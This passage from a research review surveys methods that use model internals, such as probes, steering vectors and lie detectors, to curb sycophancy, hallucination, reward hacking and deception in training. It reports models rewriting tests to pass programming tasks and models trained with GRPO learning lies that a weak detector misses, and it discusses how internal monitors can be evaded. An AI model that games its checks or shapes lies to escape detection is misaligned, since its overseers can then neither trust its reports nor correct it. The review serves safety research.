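Aamir and Bin Adil's negative result on capitulation conflicts less than it seems to with Genadi and colleagues' successful steering. Genadi and colleagues had little success steering the residual stream but succeeded with attention heads, which Aamir and Bin Adil did not examine. They also used larger models, with three and four billion parameters.

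Genadi and colleagues didn't report how often steering prevented useful corrections, but their accuracy figures allow a calculation. Unsteered Gemma-3-4B got 52.4% of its first answers right and dropped 40.7% of those, leaving 31.1% of all answers right both times. Its second answers were 42.6% right, so 11.5% of all answers must have gone from wrong to right. That is 24% of the answers that started wrong. The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

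| Steering of attention heads | Gemma, right answers dropped | Gemma, wrong answers corrected | Llama, right answers dropped | Llama, wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| Random direction | 45% | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Probe direction | 34% | 39% | 25% | 22% |

Steering the heads made both models less likely to drop right answers without making them much less likely to correct wrong ones. This is a much better result than Lee's, where the models became less likely to do either. Genadi and colleagues steered heads instead of the residual stream and also let the models write out their answers, so either choice could explain the difference. The test set was small and steering also affected the first answers, so the result needs repeating. The experiment also doesn't cover users who state something true from the start.

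Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on 16 factual claims, eight of which were true. Qwen stayed correct on all 16 under their Skeptic and Judge vectors. Under their Devil's Advocate vector, 13 answers were correct and the other three were unclear.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The AI reviewer was not blinded to which vector had produced each answer, and it checked whether the answer contained the correct fact, not whether the model agreed with the user. Eight true claims are also too few to detect moderate damage. If steering made a model reject one true claim in five, roughly the size of the effect Buchan found, the model would still accept all eight about 17% of the time.

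## Penalising sycophancy with an internal score during optimisation

A developer could use an internal score to decide which answers to reward. If that worked, the model itself would become less sycophantic, and the developer would not have to steer it every time it runs.

### A penalty inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman tried an early form of this in 2024. They fitted their sycophancy probe to the reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

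new reward = R − λS

Here R is the original reward, S is the probe's score, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, the penalty can reverse a ranking:

| Answer | R | S | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 − 0.45 = 1.55 |
| Honest | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 + 0.15 = 1.75 |

Any λ above 0.2 would put the honest answer ahead here. But if λ were too large, the probe would outweigh everything else the reward model had learned to reward, including accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 replies to each poem in a set and chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

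They tested the penalty on feedback about 300 other poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after the user claimed to like the poem and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is how often the model became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did so when the user disliked it. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's taste and 100 points for a completely sycophantic one.

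For each prompt, the researchers generated up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more comments, the gap grew under the original reward from UltraRM but shrank under the new reward. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

The probe needed 398 labelled examples, all staged. Using only opinion questions would have taught the probe to penalise any agreement, so the researchers added factual questions and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. This is a sensible precaution against the side effect Buchan found in steering, but the poem test can't show whether it worked, because a poem has no correct review.

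The test was also close to the training data. Of the 398 examples, 92 were comments on poems that a user liked or disliked, and the honest version was always neutral. A probe that simply favoured neutral comments would also have narrowed the gap, regardless of their quality.

### From choosing answers to changing the model

Papadatos and Freedman chose among OpenChat's answers without changing its weights, which limits the effect of a flawed probe. If a model writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, an answer of that kind will be chosen from a set of 32 at most 0.32% of the time, however high its reward. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes highly rewarded answers more common.

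In the example above, the exact solution for RLHF with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the sycophantic answer by e^0.4 (about 1.5) under the original reward and by e^−0.2 (about 0.8) under the new one. But the same formula favours any bad answer that the probe happens to score low.

One researcher used the same probe to select answers and to train models. The probe predicted whether a model's answer was correct, and choosing the best of 16 answers by its score raised accuracy by 12.1 points. When the researcher used the probe as the reward in reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 25 points when training started from one model and by 22 when it started from another. Training had favoured stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

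A Stanford course project tested an internal score against sycophancy itself, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with two options each. The user always claimed to be "pretty sure" of the wrong option. The project compared three rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one;
- the same, minus a text judge's score out of 100 for how far the reasoning deferred to the user, divided by 100;
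- the same as the previous reward, minus an internal score, which measured how far the answer's average activation lay along a sycophancy persona vector.

The student trained two models with the text-judge penalty and one with each of the other rewards, then compared them with the original model on 200 new questions:

| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
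| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Text-judge penalty, run 1 | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Text-judge penalty, run 2 | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Judge and internal penalties | +0.5 points | −1.69 | −2.76 |

Penalising the judge's score lowered that score, but the internal score rose in both runs. Adding the internal penalty lowered the internal score by more than one standard deviation (2.22 on the original model's answers), while the change in the judge's score was not statistically significant.

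The internal score rose because of the text the model produced. When the original model processed the new answers from run 1, its internal score rose by 0.32, about the same as the 0.29 rise in the trained model. So the judge and the vector gave conflicting scores to the same text. They probably measure different things, since the vector came partly from instructions to flatter and please the user, while the judge checked for reasoning that accepted the user's belief. With both penalties, about 73% of the fall in the internal score came from the text, and the rest came from changes in how the model processed it.

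The choice of weights may explain why the combined penalty failed. The judge's part of the reward could change by at most 1, but the internal part had no fixed limit. Lowering the internal score by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, so training concentrated on the internal score. Papadatos and Freedman avoided this imbalance by keeping their penalty smaller than the original reward. A smaller weight might have lowered both scores, but the student didn't try one.

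The student also notes that the effects were small and came from one model, one task and one persona vector, and does not conclude that internal penalties are a bad idea in general. The rise in correct answers is also weak evidence of honesty. The user was always wrong and there were only two options, so a model could have answered every question correctly by picking the one the user had not named.

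### Shortcuts, invented facts and medical advice

An internal score worked much better as part of the reward in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang targeted reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The models had to solve programming problems but could rewrite the tests that checked their programs.

Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from the average difference over 60 pairs of written sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker plans either to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or to fix the underlying problem. During training, the researchers scored each program along this direction and converted the score to z, its distance above or below the average for programs written for the same problem. They penalised only programs with a positive z, in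 one of two ways:

subtraction: r′ = r − αz

scaling: r′ = r · (1 − ασ(z))

A program that passed by rewriting the tests received a reward of 3.5, while an honest program that ran but failed the tests received 0.5. If α = 2 and the cheating program has a z of 1, subtraction reduces its reward to 1.5, still well above the honest program's. Scaling reduces it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6, which is below the honest program's. With α = 1, scaling would leave the cheating program with 0.94, still more than the honest program's 0.5. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, which cheated on 84.0% of problems after training with α = 1 and on 24.9% with α = 2.

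| Method | Phi-4-mini, cheated | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheated | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a text judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Internal score, subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Internal score, scaling | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

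Wu and Tang measured the share of problems solved using tests that the models could not rewrite. Scaling recovered most of the ability lost to cheating. For comparison, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% when it could not cheat during training. The text judge did nearly as well, and the comparison may favour scaling because Wu and Tang tuned α for their own method. Scaling at this strength also penalises false alarms heavily, because a correct program with a z just above zero loses nearly all its reward.

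Wu and Tang needed no labelled examples of cheating to find the shortcut direction, but they did need them to choose it over directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. They kept the shortcut direction because it tracked actual cheating best. The labels were easy to get, since a program either passes the real tests or doesn't. Sycophancy has no equally easy check outside questions with known answers.

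Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used internal scores to reduce hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. As Gemma-3-12B wrote long answers, one probe located its factual claims and another estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two more probes supplied the reward for good retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels for fitting the probes by checking the model's claims with web search. These labels marked real errors, as judged by another model, whereas Papadatos and Freedman used staged examples.

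The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. These last two gains require running the probes whenever the model is used. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini also graded the final results, so any weaknesses in its fact-checking would have affected both training and testing.

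The main attraction was low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing its text. Prasad and colleagues credit this with keeping the probes useful. But using a frozen copy can't be sufficient, because the Stanford project also scored answers with the original model during training, and the internal score fell without a clear improvement in behaviour. Prasad and colleagues also had a separate judge check that each correction was readable and on topic, and they rewarded a much more specific task.

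Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions from patients who each suggested a diagnosis, which was right half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Honest, correct answers always earned the highest reward, but the model still became more sycophantic.

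Penalising answers that a probe flagged had no effect on sycophancy, while penalising those that a text judge flagged helped somewhat. The researchers then lowered the threshold so that both monitors flagged more answers, replaced hard questions with easier ones and used a more capable judge. Instead of penalising answers that the probe flagged, they dropped them from training. The model learns nothing from a dropped answer, whereas a penalty can train it to lower its probe score.

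After these changes, using the probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 points and using the judge reduced it by 23.2 points, compared with training without a monitor. Both results were about as good as those from training without any reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient. The probe version lost 1.2 points of medical accuracy. Each result is an average over ten training runs, so this is stronger evidence than the single runs in the Stanford project.

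The same approach largely failed on hallucination. When Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, the improved probe method lowered hallucination by only 9 points, compared with 86.2 points for the improved judge. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those during reinforcement learning. Probes can therefore transfer poorly to the answers that training produces, as well as to new kinds of lie.

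A monitor's accuracy before training is not enough to judge whether to use it. In a programming task, simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as a real probe and judge of similar or higher accuracy. This happened because a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed a way to use a direction in training without scoring any answers. Preventative steering adds the *unwanted* direction v to the activations during fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards:

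during fine-tuning: h′ = h + αv

in use: h′ = h

Adding the sycophancy direction to a model's activations during training can reduce how much sycophancy the model learns from imitating examples. Suppose the examples are useful but sycophantic, and fitting them requires activations with a score of 3 along the sycophancy direction. The model currently scores 1, so ordinary fine-tuning would change its weights to add the missing 2. If the developer adds the 2 during training, fitting the examples requires no weight change along that direction, and the score returns to 1 when the developer stops. If the developer adds only 1.5, the weights learn the other 0.5 and the final score is 1.5. If the developer adds 3, the weights learn to subtract 1 and the final score is 0. Real fine-tuning is less tidy because a model can fit the examples in many ways besides moving along one direction.

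A penalty rewards every change that lowers the score, whether or not the change makes the answer more honest, whereas preventative steering only removes a reason to learn the trait. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that training usually takes the easiest route to a good result. An intervention therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by breaking it, but if the model can do well by learning something harmless, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the harmless lesson is to learn. Preventative steering seems to fit the second case, because the model can still learn everything useful in the examples.

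Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, give some evidence for this explanation using a related method. They first trained a small set of extra weights to show an unwanted trait, attached these while the model learned its main task, then removed them. With the extra weights attached, the model fitted its training data better from the start, which would leave it less to learn about the trait.

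Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested a case where training has an unwanted side effect that the data are not meant to teach. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. This raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training brought hallucination back to its old level but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%.

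Preventative steering on ordinary medical answers, which did not encourage sycophancy, also reduced sycophancy from its already low level to about zero, with almost no change in general knowledge. We would expect this from the simple example above. If fitting the data requires a score of 1 and the developer adds another 1, training adjusts the weights to subtract the extra 1.

In an independent test with less encouraging results, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*) fine-tuned three models on deliberately sycophantic answers. Without steering, models fine-tuned on the sycophancy and hallucination data showed the relevant trait at levels of 89–100%. At the highest strength of preventative steering, sycophancy was still 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas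 Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

Preventative steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the direction varied by model and test. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and lowered compliance from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. These are single runs, so the small changes may be noise. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, compliance on the second test rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only sycophancy and general knowledge would have missed this increase.

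Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with other methods across nine setups, where the training examples mixed a trait the model should learn with one it shouldn't, such as sycophancy or hate speech. KL regularisation did worst overall, even at its best strength for each setup. Preventative steering did better, and some versions of the removable extra weights did better still, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often taught less of the wanted one.

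Developers can use preventative steering without finding the sycophantic answers in the training data. But the right steering strength depends on how strongly the data encourage sycophancy, so developers still have to measure sycophancy after training to check the strength they chose.

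## Training with a lie detector: honest models and evasive ones

A developer can also use a detector earlier in training, to decide which answers labellers should check more carefully when comparing them. The detector then affects what the model learns without having its own term in the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether this makes a model more honest or teaches it to tell lies that the detector misses. They got both results, depending on the training method and the detector's true positive rate.

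### Sending suspicious answers to a better judge

Cundy and Gleave call their method SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detector). It assumes that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie, while costly labellers recognise lies and usually reject them. The developer buys a small number of costly labels, fits a probe to them and runs the probe on all the other answers. Answers the probe flags as lies go to a costly labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. The model then learns from the resulting preferences.

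For the experiment, the researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote these staged examples, so nobody had to catch a model lying to get them. In one example, the system prompt tells an assistant in an entertainment app that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive answer denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the context directly contradicts it, so nobody has to judge the model's intent.

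The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, halfway through the model and at the last token. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the examples, about 3,250, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. By moving the threshold, they could set the true positive rate anywhere from about 35% to 99.8%, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

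A formula stood in for the labellers. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turned these into preferences:

chance of preferring the lie = σ(reward of lie − reward of truth)

This probability is σ(1), or 73%, for an undetected lie and σ(−2), or 12%, for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, which looks like a mistake. That figure would fit a reward gap of 3, the gap between a detected lie and an undetected one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same rewards, gives about 12%.

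### When lying should stop paying

Suppose that the detector caught each lie at random with probability p, whatever the lie said. Lying would then earn on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

and telling the truth would earn 1. Truth wins when p is above 1/3. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1, so a model trained on these rewards might be expected to become honest with a detector that misses nearly a third of lies.

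Whether training with a lie detector produced an honest model or an evasive one depended on the training method. Cundy and Gleave used the same pairs of answers with two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it did not write during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy. It first uses the pairs to fit a reward model. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely.

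With GRPO, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. (The paper is not consistent about where the switch happens, and other passages put it at about 70% or 60%.) With DPO, the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 questions, show how far apart the results were:

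| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, mostly where the context described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie or where the lie was very innocuous. So training with a good detector made the model somewhat more honest than before. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

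### Why the threshold is higher than one in three

The calculation fails because detectors don't miss lies at random. Suppose the probe catches 95% of one kind of lie, which makes up 80% of the lies a model might tell, and only 20% of the rest. Its overall true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, and the average lie earns −0.4. But a lie of the less detectable kind earns 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is more than the truth earns, so a model that learns to tell only those lies does better than an honest one. If the probe always misses some kind of lie, honesty isn't the best strategy, however high the average true positive rate.

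GRPO is good at finding lies that the detector misses. Suppose that a group contains two truthful answers, a detected lie and an undetected one, with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 2. The average is 0.75, so each truthful answer beats it by 0.25 and the undetected lie beats it by 1.25. Training therefore strengthens the undetected lie five times as much as either truthful answer. The next groups will contain more answers like it, and the process repeats. DPO doesn't generate new answers during training, so the model can learn which lies go undetected only from one fixed pair of answers per question.

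It seems to have mostly failed to do so. A model that simply copied the labels would lie as often as the labels favoured lies. If t is the true positive rate, that share is

0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t

or about 23% when t is 82%. The DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave drew a similar line with their figure of 5%, which gives 17%, and took the closeness of DPO's results to the line as a sign that it had not learned to tailor its answers to the detector. The corrected line is further from the result in the table but supports the same conclusion, since the model lied less than copying would predict.

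Random spot checks would not have this weakness, because a model can't make a random check less likely by changing its wording. In a rounded version of the experiment, there are 120,000 answers, half of them lies. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% sends 48,600 answers to costly labellers, and fitting it takes another 6,000 costly labels. If the developer used those 54,600 labels on random answers instead, each lie would have a 45.5% chance of being checked and would earn an average reward of about 0.64. That is still less than the truth earns, so random checks would also have favoured honesty here. (The paper prints −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64.)

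The detector has an advantage when lies are rare. If 1% of the 120,000 answers were lies, it would flag about 2,100 answers, while random checks would still have to cover more than 40,000 to make lying unprofitable. However, Cundy and Gleave's formula includes the labels needed to find lies for fitting the detector. When one answer in 100 is a lie, collecting 3,000 lies takes about 300,000 expensive labels. A developer could avoid most of that labeling only by staging the examples, as DolusChat does, and a probe fitted to staged lies may not work on real ones.

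### How the KL penalty helps

GRPO applies KL regularisation by maximising

reward − c × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where a larger c holds the model closer. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising c brought the rate of deception down towards zero. When c was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and the writing became increasingly formulaic. With a detector that caught about 91%, changing c had much less effect. It made no significant difference to DPO, which stayed below 10% deceptive at that true positive rate even with a very weak penalty.

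The penalty can't be the only reason models trained with good detectors were honest. In the exact solution to this training problem, if an undetected lie earns one unit more reward than the truth, its odds relative to the truth are multiplied by e^(1/c), or about 22,000 at Cundy and Gleave's default of c = 0.1. The trained model would then lie most of the time, unless the reference model almost never told an undetectable lie. But the models trained at this setting with detectors above 90% were mostly honest.

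This is probably because the reward model never learned to distinguish undetected lies from the rest. A better detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the training data. In a variant where the reward model learned directly from the true rewards, it recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught 60%, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. This variant also needed a better detector before the trained model became honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that recognition alone explains such a sharp switch, since the rate of lying changed far more than recognition did.

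The labels still contained an incentive to lie, and the honest models were honest partly because an imperfect reward model failed to pass it on to them. A reward model that learned more from the same data could restore that incentive, so the result is less secure than it looks.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90% on the kind of answers the model will give, off-policy training, and strong regularisation towards an honest reference model. They also recommend a separate monitor, kept out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. However, on-policy methods usually produce better models than off-policy ones, and a true positive rate above 90% is hard to guarantee for lies that a developer has not collected. Cooney and colleagues found that every detector that read activations got much worse when training had taught the model to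 lie.

The model that lied 93% of the time did not evade the detector completely. Nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also have raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether larger models do worse under SOLiD, since larger reward models might need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. They trained Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters with another on-policy method, adjusting the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference. With a true positive rate of 99% during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Undetected lies also fell with size in Qwen models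 of up to 32 billion parameters at high true positive rates, but the trend was noisier.

At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models learned to favour undetected lies more strongly. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, which more than offset this. Starting from an honest model therefore seems to matter about as much as having a reward model that doesn't learn to favour undetected lies. The 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. To compare runs, the researchers also counted undetected lies at a fixed, very high threshold (0.999), regardless of the threshold used for labelling. In Cundy and Gleave's 8-billion-parameter model, the detector caught only about 80% of lies at that threshold, so it might have caught some of the 14% at the lower labelling threshold.

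Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested SOLiD-Defer, a variant that rejects every flagged answer without asking a costly labeller. Cundy and Gleave had found that it produced mostly honest models when the detector's true positive rate was 80–90%, but that the model from one run at 95% lied much more. They suspected that punishing truthful answers for setting off the detector had taught the reward model about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no significant increase in deception, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers.

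This is less surprising given how the pairs are labelled. When the detector flags both answers in a pair, they have the same reward and the label is random. When it flags only the lie, the label favours the truthful answer 88% of the time. If the detector flags half of truthful answers and nearly all lies, and the flags are independent, the labels are much noisier than before but still favour the truthful answer in about two-thirds of pairs.

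False alarms are a bigger problem in the standard version, where every flag costs money. For the Qwen models, detectors fitted to MASK and used on DolusChat flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. False alarms were also common when a detector was fitted to other models' answers and then used on the model's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, such a detector flagged more than half of truthful answers when set to catch a high share of lies.

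In all these experiments, the lies contradict the context, so anyone who reads the whole prompt can find them, as GPT-4o did when it graded the answers. The experiments therefore don't test lies that depend on hidden information, where a probe would have the clearest advantage over a text judge. Every comparison also pairs a truthful answer with a lie, which real preference data rarely does, and nobody measured whether the trained models had lost other abilities.

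### The dispute over training on internals

Many people in AI safety think that developers should never train on internal detectors. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces both aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz made this into a rule that developers should train on the model's final output and never on the method used to inspect how the model reached it, because that method is how they find out when something has gone wrong. Both apply Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

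The GRPO results with weak detectors match this argument's prediction, but the results with strong detectors show that the harm isn't inevitable. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the objection for language models but looks for an exception in the brain. Byrnes argues that people's compassion depends on what they believe about a friend, so reward in the brain already depends on internal states. This arrangement keeps working because reward updates desires, while beliefs are learned separately, through prediction. Training a language model mixes the two, so the reward can change the representations that the detector reads. Byrnes later added that even the separated design would reinforce a deception that happened to go undetected, which is close to what happened with GRPO.

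Nanda objects to treating training on internals as a special case. All training optimises a proxy for good behaviour, and developers accept this when training on outputs, even though models exploit the proxy there too. Some goals may also be easier to specify internally, such as behaving well for the right reason rather than because someone is watching. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training on internals does more harm than training on outputs.

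One reader replied that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations, but after training on the activations there may be nothing left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that other kinds of detector may still work after a linear probe fails. Nanda is more worried about refitting a probe every hundred steps or so, because that could gradually train away whatever makes the model readable by probes. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably fit a new one when training ends.

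In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team goes further and expects that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will find it harder to hide things from probes than from monitors that read text. The team gives two reasons. One is that models depend on their internal representations for other work, so it is hard for post-training to build new ones, and suppressing the old ones tends to damage the model's abilities. The other is that ordinary training puts much more pressure on outputs than on activations.

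These arguments about what training is likely to do apply less well once a detector helps decide the reward, because training then puts direct pressure on internal features. A model can also evade a probe without hiding a representation. Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, as Prasad and colleagues did with their reward probes, and the trained model still learned to evade a weak detector by changing its text. Running a probe on a frozen copy of the original model therefore seems to protect the probe only when it misses few failures.

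After SOLiD training, Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted the probe to the trained models' own activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception barely changed. This is some evidence that training had not moved the sign of deception elsewhere in the activations, since a new probe might then have found lies that the old one missed. But their KL limit kept the models close to where they started. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that models directly rewarded for evading internal monitors can defeat some kinds but not others.

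### Training a model to lie detectably

If training can make lies harder to detect, it might also make them easier to detect. One researcher tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*. The researcher fitted a probe to role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, then fine-tuned the model to make the probe's predictions more accurate. A KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, because in early attempts without one the model soon stopped writing coherent text.

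Fine-tuning made the probe more accurate on role-playing examples not used in training, but less accurate on lies prompted in other ways. Before fine-tuning, the probe had worked well when the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest and reasonably well on another set of paired prompts, but it had failed on insider trading. Letting fine-tuning change fewer weights recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

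The researcher gives odds of five to one that the model had strengthened some feature common to the role-playing examples and unrelated to deception, rather than a real sign of one kind of lie. In either case, a developer who tested only on role-play would have concluded that the model had become more transparent, even though its other lies had become harder to detect. This is one small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a narrow training set remains a problem even when the model is trained to help the probe detect its lies.

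### Keeping one detector out of training

The dispute depends partly on what a developer could do with a good detector instead of training on it, such as using it only to test the finished model. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains the difference with a search for a French speaker. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase and choose the first who can, you will probably get someone who speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds to anyone who can say that phrase, people who don't speak French will look it up. The poster, like training on the detector, rewards passing the test, so passing no longer shows that someone speaks French.

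A test still has to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones well enough to be useful. If only 1% of candidate models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* puts the problem in terms of probabilities. Suppose training would produce an honest model 50% of the time, a schemer that the monitor catches 40% of the time, and a schemer that it misses 10% of the time. If training against the monitor removes only the schemers it catches, the chance of an honest model rises to 50/60, or 83%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, from 10% to 17%.

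Testing models and starting again until one passes would give the same 83%. Whether training is the better choice therefore depends on what it does to the models that the monitor would have caught. In this example, training does better than testing only if more than five in six of them become honest. It does worse if fewer do and the rest learn to pass while still scheming. Testing also gives the developer an alarm 40% of the time, which is valuable if it helps them understand what went wrong. After successful training every model passes, so the developer can no longer learn anything from a pass on that monitor.

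This is the case for having several detectors and keeping at least one out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) suggests that training on sufficiently strong and varied measures of good behaviour may be safe, but that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it was not used in training. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) rejects a blanket ban on such training and argues that the danger lies in training on every reliable method, which leaves none to check the result.

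A reserved detector is independent only if it misses different lies from the detector used in training. Two linear probes built from similar examples probably miss many of the same lies, so training against one could also defeat the other. A developer could test for this by training against one detector and measuring how well the others find the lies that remain. Nanda points out that no current lie detector is reliable enough to serve as a reserved check, which weakens the argument both for reserving detectors and for training on them.

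### What developers do with internal detectors

Public documents from 2026 describe developers using internal detectors mostly to monitor and test models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has a section on monitoring internal activations at scale during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts from post-training and looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. It flagged transcripts in which one of these features had an activation in its top 1%, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

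Flagging transcripts in this way keeps the detector out of the reward, but the detector could still influence training if staff respond to flags by changing the tasks or the rewards. That pressure would be much weaker than a penalty on every answer. Over many rounds, though, it would favour models that the detector doesn't flag.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes using steering as an aid to testing. Researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then repeated tests, including ones for deception and sycophancy. This addresses the worry that a model might behave well only because it recognises a test.

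Anthropic reports in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. Probes detect lies told on instruction best, so these lies would be a reasonable first target for SOLiD or a similar method.

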